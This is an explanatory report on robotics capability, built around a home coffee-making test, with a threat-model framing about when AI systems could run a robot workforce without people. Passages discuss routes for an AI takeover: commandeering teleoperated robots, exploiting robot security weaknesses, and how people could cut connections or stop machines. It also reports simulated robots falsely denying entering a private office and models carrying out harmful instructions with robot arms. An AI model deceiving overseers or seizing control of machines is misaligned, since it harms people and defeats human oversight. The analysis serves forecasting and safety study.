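Other companies are selling or testing cleaning robots. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service. Rivière and Denain mention Loki Robotics, whose robots cleaned offices and campuses in eight-hour shifts for over six months but needed remote operators in many unusual situations. The most useful measure of autonomy would be the share of working time in which a robot needs an operator, which companies could easily record.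 It would also be worth having a 1X expert steer NEO through a Coffee test to check whether the robot's body is good enough to pass.

### Scoring the steps

Two more of Figure's demonstrations are relevant to particular steps of the Coffee test. In *Project Go-Big*, robots that had learned from video of people navigated cluttered homes in response to spoken commands. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot with touch sensors and palm cameras that can pick out individual pills, so it may be able to separate one paper filter from a stack.

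The last column of the table is a judgement about how a good robot would do in a randomly chosen home without remote help.

| Step | Best evidence | Kind of evidence | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and conversation | Robots that follow spoken commands (Figure) | Company demonstration | Close on conversation, but the doorstep is largely untried |
| Finding the kitchen | Robots that find their way through cluttered homes (Figure) | Company demonstration | Close, if there are no stairs |
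| Finding supplies | A robot that found tablets in a drawer in one laboratory kitchen (Berliner Zeitung) | Researchers' own demonstration | Far |
| Working the machine | Memo's espresso (Jacobs) | Company demonstration | Close on a familiar machine, far on an unfamiliar one |
| Pouring | Robots that water plants but spill and wet the leaves (Rivière and Denain) | Company demonstrations | Partway |
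| Serving | Memo's delivery of the cup (Jacobs) | Company demonstration | Fairly close, though carrying a full cup between rooms is harder |
| Recovering from mistakes | Helix 2.5's second tries in 30 homes (Infobae) | Company trial | Partway, and mostly for missed grasps and bad folds |

No independent test in unfamiliar homes provides evidence for any of the steps, and a company trial in such homes provides evidence only for recovery. The rows also cover different robots. Neither Memo nor Helix 2.5 has had to do what the other did, and combining their skills in one machine would take further work. A company that prepared specifically for the Coffee test could perhaps pass in one home fairly soon, but a robot today would probably fail in most randomly chosen homes.

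Finding supplies may be the hardest step for present robots. Figure's toys lay on floors, sofas and tables, where a camera could see them, while coffee is usually behind a cupboard door. The robot has to guess which door to open first, recognise an unlabelled jar, and decide when to give up and ask. Then it may face a machine with controls it has never seen. Even a robot with excellent hands could run out of time before it has anything to pour. Both problems require knowledge as much as movement, and much of what people know about kitchens and coffee machines is already in the text and pictures that general AI models learn from.

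## How well general AI models control robots

General AI models such as GPT and Claude learn mainly from text and images, and their developers did not design them to move machines. If they can control robots anyway, this could change the timing and means of an AI takeover. Robots would improve whenever the general models did, without companies having to record thousands more hours of robot movements. An AI system capable of attempting a takeover could also operate machines that people have already bought and installed.

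*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, describes progress in robotics as only weakly tied so far to progress in the most advanced general models. Robotics companies mostly scale up their own neural networks, using their own data. They use vision-language models to interpret instructions, but small ones are already good enough for that.

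Anthropic's work with a robot dog suggests that general AI models are getting better at controlling robots. In August 2025 two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to write programs that would connect to the dog's sensors, steer it, track its position and make it fetch a beach ball. Only one team had Claude's help. Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, got stuck on connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the exercise with Opus 4.7 and no human programmers. Opus 4.7 took less than ten minutes on the four tasks that both teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it.

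Anthropic had not specifically tried to improve its models at robotics, so the gain came from general progress. That is good evidence that better AI can make an existing machine more useful, although Anthropic was testing its own model and ran only three trials. Opus 4.7 also failed at the last task. It could get the dog behind the ball but could not nudge the ball home. People managed this with a hand-held controller after some practice.

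### How much the model has to control

A general model can control each of a robot's motors directly, or it can choose where the robot goes and leave the leg movements to other software. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found in *Claude plays robotics* that this choice affects the result as much as the choice of model does. The table gives some of their results, all from simulations.

| What the general model controls | What other software does | Result |
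|---|---|---|
| A humanoid's motors, directly or through code it writes | Nothing | No model ever got the robot to stand up from the floor |
| The movements of an arm's gripper | Turns them into joint movements | 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks completed |
| A robot dog's direction and speed | Moves the legs and keeps the dog balanced | Best model scored 54 out of 100 on 11 navigation tasks |
| Supervision of a vision-language-action model | Moves the arm | Much better than direct control, but worse overall than the vision-language-action model alone |

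Supervision, at least by the strongest general models, helped with tasks that the vision-language-action model could not do by itself. Weaker general models often interfered with movements that would have worked.

General models struggle to control robots directly, partly because they respond slowly. Keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the model was computing, so a real robot would have done worse. An arm bolted to a table can wait between commands, so slow models already have some use there.

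Ready-made software also matters when the model writes a program in advance. Researchers from Nvidia and three American universities tested twelve leading models on writing such programs, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*. In a single attempt, no model matched the reliability of programs written by people. Giving the models more computing time for each task closed the gap.

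### HomeBody

Researchers at Stanford and Caltech have built a system in which a general AI model plans what a robot does and ready-made skills carry out the movements. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall.

1. The researchers tell the robot that it is a kitchen robot and should explore. Astra chooses where to go and look, while cameras and a laser scanner record the room.
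2. Astra uses the recordings to build a digital copy of the kitchen in simulation software. The copy serves as a memory of where things are once they are out of view.
3. A person gives an instruction. Astra chooses one of five skills (walk somewhere, pick something up, put it down, open a drawer, or take something out of a drawer) and the object or place to use it on.
4. Ordinary software on a gaming laptop computes how the arm should move.
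5. If the hand misses, the robot tries another grip or stands somewhere else. If that fails too, the software reports the problem to Astra, which changes the plan.

In the first task, the robot had to gather bags of coffee on the kitchen island and throw away cartons of milk and juice that had gone bad. In the second, a person said they had forgotten their medicine but didn't say where it was. Astra searched its stored pictures and found the right drawer. The robot opened the drawer, handed over the medicine and threw away another carton.

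The researchers had no training data from this kitchen and trained no new movements for it. They can also replace Astra with another model, so the same robot could improve as soon as a developer released a better planner. But people had to build the five skills first, and none of the five can press a button, unscrew a lid or pour, so even a perfect planner could not make coffee with them. The researchers can add skills, and how quickly they or Astra could do so matters more for the forecast than the two finished tasks.

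Berliner Zeitung lists the system's limits, several of which the researchers mention themselves. They have shown it doing two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. The robot stands still between actions because Astra runs in a remote data centre and takes time to respond. The motors in its fingers overheat during longer use. Building the digital copy takes time and money, and in a Coffee test the exploration would count against the 20-minute limit. Parts of the video of the robot reaching into the drawer run at 14 times normal speed.

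### A person in place of the robot

In 2025, someone in London tested Claude Sonnet 4.5's planning separately from dexterity by acting as the robot. He sent Claude photographs of his flat and followed its written instructions for making coffee. He had the hands and balance of an ordinary adult, so nearly everything that went wrong was due to what Claude saw or decided, or to a misunderstanding between them.

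Claude had trouble from the start. It confused the doors in the hallway, mistook a thermos mug for a coffee press, and mistook a container of cocoa for instant coffee even though a jar of instant coffee stood beside it. It settled for heating water in a saucepan because no photograph had yet shown the kettle, and it never asked for a wide view of the room. It needed help to eventually make an acceptable mug of coffee.

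A reader counted three mistakes that Claude could not have put right without that help. If a person needs seven minutes for the task, that is one failure for every 2.3 minutes of human work. Assuming that failures are equally likely at every moment, the chance of getting through t minutes without one is:

chance of no failure = e^(−t / 2.3)

The 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which this chance falls to one half. Here it is 2.3 × ln 2, or about 1.6 minutes. By the same formula, Claude has only a 5% chance of getting through all seven minutes. Three mistakes in one flat are very little data, and the 95% confidence interval for the horizon runs from 33 seconds to 8 minutes. Even so, a 20-minute horizon is very unlikely for that model.

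A robot test from the same year had a similar result. Tom's Hardware's *Stressed-out AI-powered robot vacuum cleaner goes into meltdown* reports that Andon Labs put general models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner, which had to find a packet of butter in an office and deliver it to the person who wanted it. The task needed almost no dexterity, but the best model succeeded only 40% of the time, compared with 95% for people.

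These results are now out of date. Other people have since repeated the coffee experiment at home with newer models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made no real mistakes in a fairly small, tidy flat. GPT-5.5 needed six minutes and made one debatable error, telling the person to turn on the tap before opening the kettle. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 did badly in another home, where Claude had the person press the wrong button on an espresso machine several times and then suggested reporting the machine as broken. The homes, the people and the amount of help all differed, so these trials cannot rank the models. But they suggest that, in an easy home, some general models can now plan the whole task and the robot's hands are the larger obstacle.

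### From plans to grasps

RoboCurve, an American company that runs independent tests of robots, has let general models direct a pair of real robot arms. The model sees camera images and specifies where each arm should go. Berliner Zeitung reports, second-hand, that GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 in 8 of 20. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts.

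Twenty attempts are enough to show that Astra succeeds less often on the harder task. Its true success rate is probably between 75% and nearly 100% on the easy task and between 1% and 32% on the harder one. Making coffee includes several steps that are harder than putting a block in a bowl.

Robotics researchers were nevertheless surprised. Earlier general models mostly gave instructions that a specialised model had to carry out, whereas Astra can itself choose the gripper's positions. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra did very well at tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest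 possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths. Astra's lead is less impressive given that a few more precise tasks could have put one of them first.

The same pattern appears when general models control a whole humanoid. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published in late November, describes a test of nine models on a simulated G1. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. A separate controller kept the robot upright.

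All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing a package. Most usually played a melody correctly on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the researchers had told them it was fragile.

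Scores rose very quickly between versions. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, scored 46.1 out of 100. Less than twelve weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 and succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 29.1 in version 5.1 to 57.5 in version 5.2. These scores come from a simulator and include partial credit, and the averages hide the lack of progress on laundry. General models cannot yet replace specialised training for handling cloth. By comparison, Figure's specially trained robots folded towels successfully in 62% of their attempts in real homes.

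Some of the slowness may be easier to fix. RoboCurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with real arms, then gave it new control tools that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong gives the results:

| | Original tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model | $164.34 | $12.72 |

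The model was the same in both cases, so results from the first weeks after a model's release may underestimate what it can do with better software around it. Even the improved version is far from economical, since it costs about $190 an hour and is very slow at what a person does in seconds.

Researchers disagree about whether general models will replace specialised ones. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could plausibly both reason and move a robot well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over everything, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. For the next few years, combining general and specialised models seems more likely than using either alone. In the household benchmark by Mao and colleagues, a general model working with a vision-language-action model beat either one alone. General models could also speed up robotics without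 controlling robots, by producing simulated rooms and training data for the specialised models.

### Good behaviour in text and in a robot

Developers test the honesty and safety of general models mostly in text. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, checked whether the results carry over to robots. They gave the five latest Claude models then on general release six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the text version, but with a robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had.

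Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, and they warn that the rates do not show how often such failures would happen in the real world. The important result is the contrast with the text version, which suggests that a model with no failures in text can be considerably less safe in a robot than it looks.

A robot that brings a child a knife because it has misread the scene is dangerous, but such mistakes would also make it bad at seizing power. The false denials are more worrying, since an AI attempting a takeover would have to hide what it was doing. Still, they fall far short of a plan, because a model can give a false answer about one room without having any lasting aim. The 62 also includes models that only suspected they had been in the office.

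RoboCurve has tested whether models refuse dangerous instructions when they control real robot arms. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes 300 trials in which three models received instructions such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll but none of its 80 other instructions, and it completed 34 of those 80 tasks. Astra refused twice on safety grounds in 100 trials and completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted. These results are evidence that a person could misuse such a robot fairly easily, but only weak evidence about takeover, because the models were following people's instructions.

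### What control would take besides skill

AI systems could make good use of only some existing robots. Epoch AI notes that the large majority of industrial robots follow scripts or human operators. A general model could perhaps rewrite a script, but a welding arm bolted to a car factory's floor can reach only what the factory brings to it. Remotely operated robots would be easier to use in other ways, since they already have cameras, a network connection and remote controls. A sufficiently skilled model could replace the operator without any change to the machine. An AI might also gain unauthorized access through security weaknesses in robots and the systems that manage them.

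The network connection is also a weak point. Astra is far too large to run on a robot, so anyone who cuts the connection cuts the robot off from its planner. A smaller onboard model could keep the robot safe or let it finish a simple job, but it would probably handle surprises less well.

Robots also have to recharge. In the Andon Labs trials, one robot vacuum cleaner repeatedly failed to dock with its charger as its battery ran down. The general model controlling it produced pages of increasingly frantic text without solving the problem. A better dock might have prevented this, but a robot that works away from its base still needs a charger it can reach.

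Wear and overheating are harder to avoid. In RoboCurve's safety trials, 25 of the 300 attempts ended because an arm overheated. At that rate, a robot has only about an even chance of getting through eight attempts in a row without an arm overheating. An overheated arm may only need to cool down, but someone has to replace a broken finger motor. General models that cannot yet get a shirt into a washing machine are unlikely to be able to do that repair with another robot, so for now they would need human technicians.

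People near a robot can also easily stop it by pressing its emergency switch, taking out the battery or shutting a door, but stopping thousands in different buildings would take the same kind of coordination as disconnecting data centres. Owners who relied on the robots for deliveries, care or electricity repairs might hesitate to stop them, even if every machine had a working switch.

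## How close robots are to general work in factories and shops

A robot workforce that kept AI systems running would work mainly in power stations, chip factories, mines and warehouses, rather than in kitchens. Industrial robots are therefore more direct evidence than household robots about when AI systems could do without people. Industrial work is also easier in one respect, because a company can rearrange a factory to suit its robots. Robots already do some industrial jobs well enough for companies to pay for them, but most of these jobs consist of moving things from one place to another.

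### Why factory arms do not count

The consultancy Deloitte predicted that the world could have 5.5 million installed industrial robots by 2026. Most industrial robots follow a fixed program, so they can't switch to another job until an engineer reprograms them and perhaps rebuilds the station around them.

People also have to keep the arms working. An old, undated article in Reliable Plant says the body shop of BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, had 477 robots and 106 technicians to maintain the equipment. That is one technician for every 4.5 robots, though the ratio may well have changed since. BMW Group says many robots at its Munich plant are so hard to reach that replacing their welding tongs can take hours. It has been fitting sensors that measure friction in the tongs three times a shift, so that software can report wear early. This automates the inspection, but technicians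 still have to replace the tongs. More arms of this kind would therefore mean more repair work that AI systems would need general-purpose robots to do.

Rivière and Denain describe a sceptical view that more dexterous robots would add little, because manufacturers may have already divided their work into narrow tasks for machines and thinking for people, leaving few jobs where robots' lack of dexterity is the obstacle. The counterargument is that general robots could open automation to smaller firms that can't afford a custom assembly line. Both arguments concern commercial value. For a self-sustaining robot workforce, the few remaining manual jobs matter far more than their share of the wage bill would suggest.

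### What robots do on their own

Rivière and Denain graded industrial and navigation tasks on the same five-step scale as household chores. Three of the eight tasks below involve only moving from place to place, and all three have moved beyond the laboratory.

| Task | Grade in February 2026 | Reliability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human |
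| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% in a one-hour demonstration | A quarter of human speed |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | 100% for four rigid connectors in easy reach, no attempt at the full task | 27 seconds a connector |
| Insert small objects such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Often low or unclear | A third to a fifth of human speed |
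| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | No attempt at the full task | Unknown |
| Inspect things underwater | Production deployment | Probably well above 99% | 1.5 knots |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | High, though wheeled robots sometimes get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels |
| Carry a person through a large building | Pilot deployment | Probably high, but not measured | Walking pace or slower |

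The best warehouse robots still need people for parts of the job. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that handles items from books to bags of sweets, works in an area closed to people and alerts a worker when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to the right container.

Robots also do steady paid work in laundries. Rivière and Denain report that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate and at about 60% of human speed. In three months, its commercial version folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients, who accepted 99% of them. A robot can evidently earn money with a skill it has learned from data, at least when the items are nearly identical.

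Navigation is easier than handling objects because small errors rarely matter. A robot can be ten centimetres off course as it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Mining companies already run thousands of driverless haulage trucks with little human oversight, and a $29,000 drone can inspect boilers, cooling towers and mine shafts on its own. Machines can therefore often find faults in AI's supporting infrastructure that no machine can yet fix. Battery life and terrain also limit where robots can work. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough or sloping ground.

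### Humanoids at work

The most detailed account of a humanoid in a factory is Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. During an 11-month deployment at Spartanburg, Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial arms welded them. The Figure robots had to place each part within five millimetres of the right position. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that Figure used two robots. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, working ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday.

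Figure aimed for its robots to complete a cycle of three parts in 84 seconds, place the parts correctly in over 99% of cycles, and need no human interventions during a shift. It has not published how often they met these targets. Its total of 90,000 parts works out to 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds of running time, compared with the target of 84. Pauses elsewhere on the line could explain much of the difference, so this doesn't show that the robots were slow. The robots averaged about 240 cycles a shift, so even with 99% accuracy, two or three loads a shift would be wrong, and the robot or a person would have to correct them.

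The forearm failed more often than any other part, and Figure simplified the wrist electronics in its next model. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, BMW's own account, quotes a company executive who calls the work a pilot. BMW has moved on to Figure 03, which has to pick loose parts out of containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. This is a more general skill because the parts can lie at any angle or hide one another. But Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes only a first demonstration and gives no hours or error rates.

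Agility Robotics, an American company, seems to have gone further commercially. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* reports that Agility's Digit robot has moved more than 100,000 storage boxes for the logistics firm GXO under a paid contract. This is fairly weak evidence, because New Market Pitch sells market research and a count of boxes doesn't measure how much help the robot needed.

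*Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports an agreement announced by the robot maker AGIBOT and calls it China's first large-scale commercial deployment of such robots in industry. In an earlier three-hour live broadcast, the robots moved over 800 boxes a shift. They completed two "shifts" in that time, so a shift cannot have meant a working day.

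In a later, longer trial in June 2026, AGIBOT's G2 robots, which have two arms on a wheeled base, worked at a tablet factory in Nanchang for over 64 hours across six days. AGIBOT (2026) claims 64,828 tasks with 99.99% success, which would mean six or seven failures. Zhang (2026), in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, confirms that it was a commercial production line. If the figure is right, the robots were reliable enough for this job, but it is much weaker evidence about other jobs. According to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026), the company took four months from the start of the project to deployment, including 36 hours of debugging on site. That is quick for factory automation, but a new employee could probably learn to move tablets in a day.

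Rivière and Denain report that humanoid robots at CATL, a Chinese battery maker, plug connectors into battery packs, and that CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed. The connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, which robots usually handle badly. CATL is a customer of Galbot, a Chinese robot company. Galbot says it has thousands of orders for its S1 industrial robot and hundreds already at work, according to The Standard's *Mainland embodied AI firm Galbot opens first autonomous retail stores in HK*.

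Tesla has much less to report, because its Optimus humanoid so far provides evidence only of manufacturing plans. The company began producing the robot on a factory line in October 2026, but the first units will collect training data before they do any productive work (Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día*, 2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says the company still has to improve the robot's durability and its ability to do open-ended tasks (iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*). He expects customers to receive the first robots in about a year and to use them initially for dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs (cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*).

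Many humanoids do no industrial work, so a company's total deliveries are a poor guide to how many of its robots do useful labour. Qazinform's *China's first 7S humanoid robot store showcases industry ambitions* describes a shop in Wuhan that took almost 615,000 yuan, about $88,600, in its first two months. Its manager mentions rentals for commercial events and attractions such as robot football. AGIBOT's range includes one model for receptions and another for science teaching, alongside the G2 Max, which stacks goods in warehouses and can briefly lift 50 kg with both arms (Leikeji). That is three times the weight that won the humanoid weightlifting title in Beijing, which suggests that a wheeled machine is often the better choice for heavy work.

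### A day in a Shanghai shop

Shops are a harder test than factories because customers wander about, move the goods and ask for things. In early November 2026, AGIBOT put six G2 robots in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours and broadcast the event live. One greeted customers, two fetched products and looked after the shelves, one made coffee, one ran the till and heated food, and one cleaned tables. To make the work harder, the organisers mixed ordinary cola with sugar-free, moved the chewing gum and blocked the aisles with people and boxes.

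The robots logged 1,730 tasks, which NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* breaks down:

| Task | Number |
|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 |
| Checking and restocking shelves | 277 |
| Fetching and delivering products | 369 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Serving hot food | 126 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |

Four robots passed the company's own examination and two failed. One, a shelf robot, was too slow to detect what had sold, so it fell behind on restocking. The other, the cleaning robot, came across a full rubbish bin, which is an ordinary event in a shop. It left its route, rolled out of the shop and did not come back.

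Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, points out that 39.5% of the tasks were greetings or customer service, which are hard to compare with handling objects. Without them, the six robots averaged about seven tasks an hour each. This is a poor measure of how fast they could work, because it depended on customer demand. A larger problem is that AGIBOT has not published independently checked figures for human interventions, downtime or cost. The robots may also have depended on the shop's staff, who were there throughout according to *Гуманоидные роботы AgiBot G2 целый день работали в круглосуточном магазине*. Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026) describes the event mainly as advertising.

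Still, 147 coffees are much better evidence of repeated success than one espresso in a demonstration kitchen. But robots are not much closer to passing the Coffee test as a result, because this one used a single coffee station in one shop and never had to search an unfamiliar kitchen. The trial also provides little evidence about whether any one robot could have done all six jobs, since each did only its own.

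Hongqi Chain, a Chinese supermarket company, started developing robots in 2025 for its own use in unstaffed shops. In July 2026 it announced that it planned to stop, according to Yicai's *红旗连锁：拟终止机器人无人售货系统研发* (2026). The project had produced some results but was not ready for large-scale commercial use, and Hongqi cited the return on its investment among its reasons. It said it would instead expand its service for monitoring shops remotely at night and during the day.

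Other companies have carried on. Galbot opened three shops in Hong Kong where, according to The Standard, a humanoid takes orders, fetches products and talks to customers without teleoperation. Four more robot shops opened in the Chinese city of Hefei in August (People's Daily Online's *Hefei in Anhui launches robot-run stores in commercial districts* (2026)). These openings don't contradict Hongqi's decision, because fetching a bottle from a known shelf is a much narrower job than running a shop. Hongqi's announcement is in some ways stronger evidence about cost, since companies rarely announce that they have given up. But it concerns one company's system, and a better or cheaper robot could change the conclusion.

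### What a useful hour costs

A robot doesn't draw a wage, but it can still cost more than a person. The cost of getting as much work from it as a person does in an hour is:

cost per useful hour = (price / lifetime hours + running cost + supervision) / speed relative to a person

Rivière and Denain give prices of $20,000 for 1X's NEO, $130,000 for Figure 03 and an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 for Stretch. The table uses these prices, with $400,000 for Stretch. Everything else is an assumption: each robot lasts 10,000 hours, electricity and repairs cost $2 an hour, and a supervisor costs $30 an hour, the same as the worker the robot would replace. The assumed speed of a quarter of a human's matches Figure's package-sorting demonstration, and the speed for Stretch is a guess.

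| Robot price | Speed relative to a person | Robots per supervisor | Cost per robot hour | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.25 | 1 | $34 | $136 |
| $20,000 | 0.25 | 10 | $7 | $28 |
| $20,000 | 0.25 | No supervisor | $4 | $16 |
| $130,000 | 0.25 | 10 | $18 | $72 |
| $130,000 | 1 | 10 | $18 | $18 |
| $400,000 | 1.5 | 10 | $45 | $30 |

The cheapest robot costs only $4 an hour to own and run, but with a full-time supervisor it costs more than four times as much as the local worker for the same work. Because the robot is slow, each hour's worth of useful work requires more paid hours of both robot and supervisor. Even with a remote operator at $5 an hour, an hour's worth of useful work would cost $36, which is still more than the local worker costs and seven times what the operator earns in an hour.

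Durability matters almost as much for an expensive machine. If a $130,000 robot lasted only 1,250 hours, the running time that Figure reported at BMW, the purchase price alone would come to $104 an hour. Figure retired those robots because it had a new model, so they may not have worn out. The formula also leaves out installation, which could easily be the largest cost if each new job takes months of engineering.

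The amount of human labour that robots still needed would matter to AI systems that had taken power, even if money did not. This amount is the share of each hour in which a person has to help, divided by the robot's speed relative to a person's. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed and needs 15 minutes of help an hour therefore saves no labour. A general AI model could supervise the robots instead, but at the roughly $190 an hour that RoboCurve's improved set-up cost to run, constant supervision by GPT-6 Astra would cost far more than a person. Using it makes sense at present only if the robot rarely needs help.

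### The work furthest away

Nearly everything AI systems depend on contains cables, but so far robots can connect them only where they are easy to reach. Inside a PC case, a robot would have to see past other parts, fit its hand into a small gap and route the cable through it. Rivière and Denain found that nobody had tried the whole task. Server racks and substation cabinets would present many of the same difficulties, and some of this equipment carries dangerous voltages.

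To repair something, a robot must work out what is wrong, take the thing apart and put it back together. Even simple assembly is still at an early stage. In the closest demonstration to building IKEA furniture, a robot from Berkeley positioned one kind of plank while a person did all the screwing. The plank for the final step had special handles to make it easier to grip.

Construction sites change every day, so builders can't arrange them around robots as warehouse operators can arrange a warehouse. Specialised machines already do some demolition, bricklaying and surveying, and fully automating even these steps would be major progress. But AI systems that needed to build new power stations would also need robots for all the work between these steps.

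Predictions about which of these tasks will take longest deserve some caution, since Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key without the force sensors that Holson had thought they would need. But Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on those particular locks. CATL's connectors are a similar case. Both tasks looked very hard until a company chose one version and collected enough data on it, but repair crews rarely get to choose which version they work on.

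## How to forecast when the capability arrives

CATL's robots can plug in one kind of connector, but no robot can yet repair whatever breaks in a substation. People can forecast when robots will be able to by checking how earlier predictions turned out, asking experts or traders, extending a measured trend, or arguing about what robots can learn with present methods. None of these gives a reliable date by itself, but they go wrong in different ways, so it is worth comparing them.

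### The record of past predictions

Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive, and titled their chart "Robotics is always about a decade away". In 1983 a Wall Street analyst told TIME that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020.

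Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a number. It applies when all we know is that something has failed to happen for n years in a row:

chance that it happens in the next m years = m / (n + m + 1)

If we count from 1983, there have been 43 years without general-purpose robots, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10/54, or 19%, chance that they arrive in the next ten years. Counting from 2005 gives 31%. The starting year is arbitrary, and the rule ignores everything we know about the robots themselves.

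That is a serious omission, because no robot in 1983 or 2005 could fold towels in homes it had never entered. Bhamidipaty and colleagues think the robots are now coming, partly because vision-language-action models can cope with unfamiliar places and general AI models are surprisingly good at controlling robot arms. But their collection includes predictions by researchers as well as by industry and the press, and the researchers presumably thought they had good evidence too. The record is a good reason not to be confident of an early date, but not a good reason to put the chance of one near zero.

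Some predictions have set the date too early, mostly those about useful robots in ordinary homes. Holson set the date too late for his hardest tasks, but he required only one good video of each. People seem to underestimate both how soon a robot will first do a task and how long it will then take to do it reliably.

Rodney Brooks published dated predictions in 2018 and has graded them every January since (Los Angeles Times, *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, 2026). He predicted that a robot able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, would appear no earlier than 2028. In January 2026 he wrote that no general-purpose solution was in sight. He thinks his predictions have held up well and that his errors were mostly too optimistic. But a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the technology arrives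 before the named year, so anyone could get a perfect score by naming distant years. His record is therefore good evidence that enthusiasts' forecasts have been too early, but much weaker evidence of when the robots will arrive.

Enthusiasts still predict very short timelines. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that humanoids would match human ability that year, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026). In Figure's trial that September, robots still failed 44% of their attempts at three household chores. Elon Musk has said that Optimus could go on public sale by the end of 2027. A public sale would be weak evidence of the robot's ability, since 1X already sells a humanoid that needs a remote operator for the harder chores.

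### What experts and traders expect

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) quotes Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, on when robots will be part of daily life. Three years ago he would have said probably not in his lifetime, two years ago maybe ten years, and now he says five to ten. His forecast changed greatly between the first two answers, but the date he expects has hardly moved since. Ten years from 2024 is 2034, and five to ten years from 2026 is 2031 to 2036.

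Robotics engineers at the software company SoftServe are somewhat more cautious. In an in-house survey, 44% said robots would become a familiar part of ordinary households in five to ten years, and 41% said it would take longer, according to 24 Техно's *Опрос SoftServe показал, когда роботы станут частью повседневной жизни*. The question is vague, since people bought about 34 million consumer robots in 2025, mostly single-job machines such as robot vacuums. The engineers' list of the hardest goals is more useful. It includes humanoids that can do almost any task, machines that learn a new movement from a spoken instruction, and systems that fully replace skilled workers such as electricians. To do without people, AI systems would need something close to the last of these.

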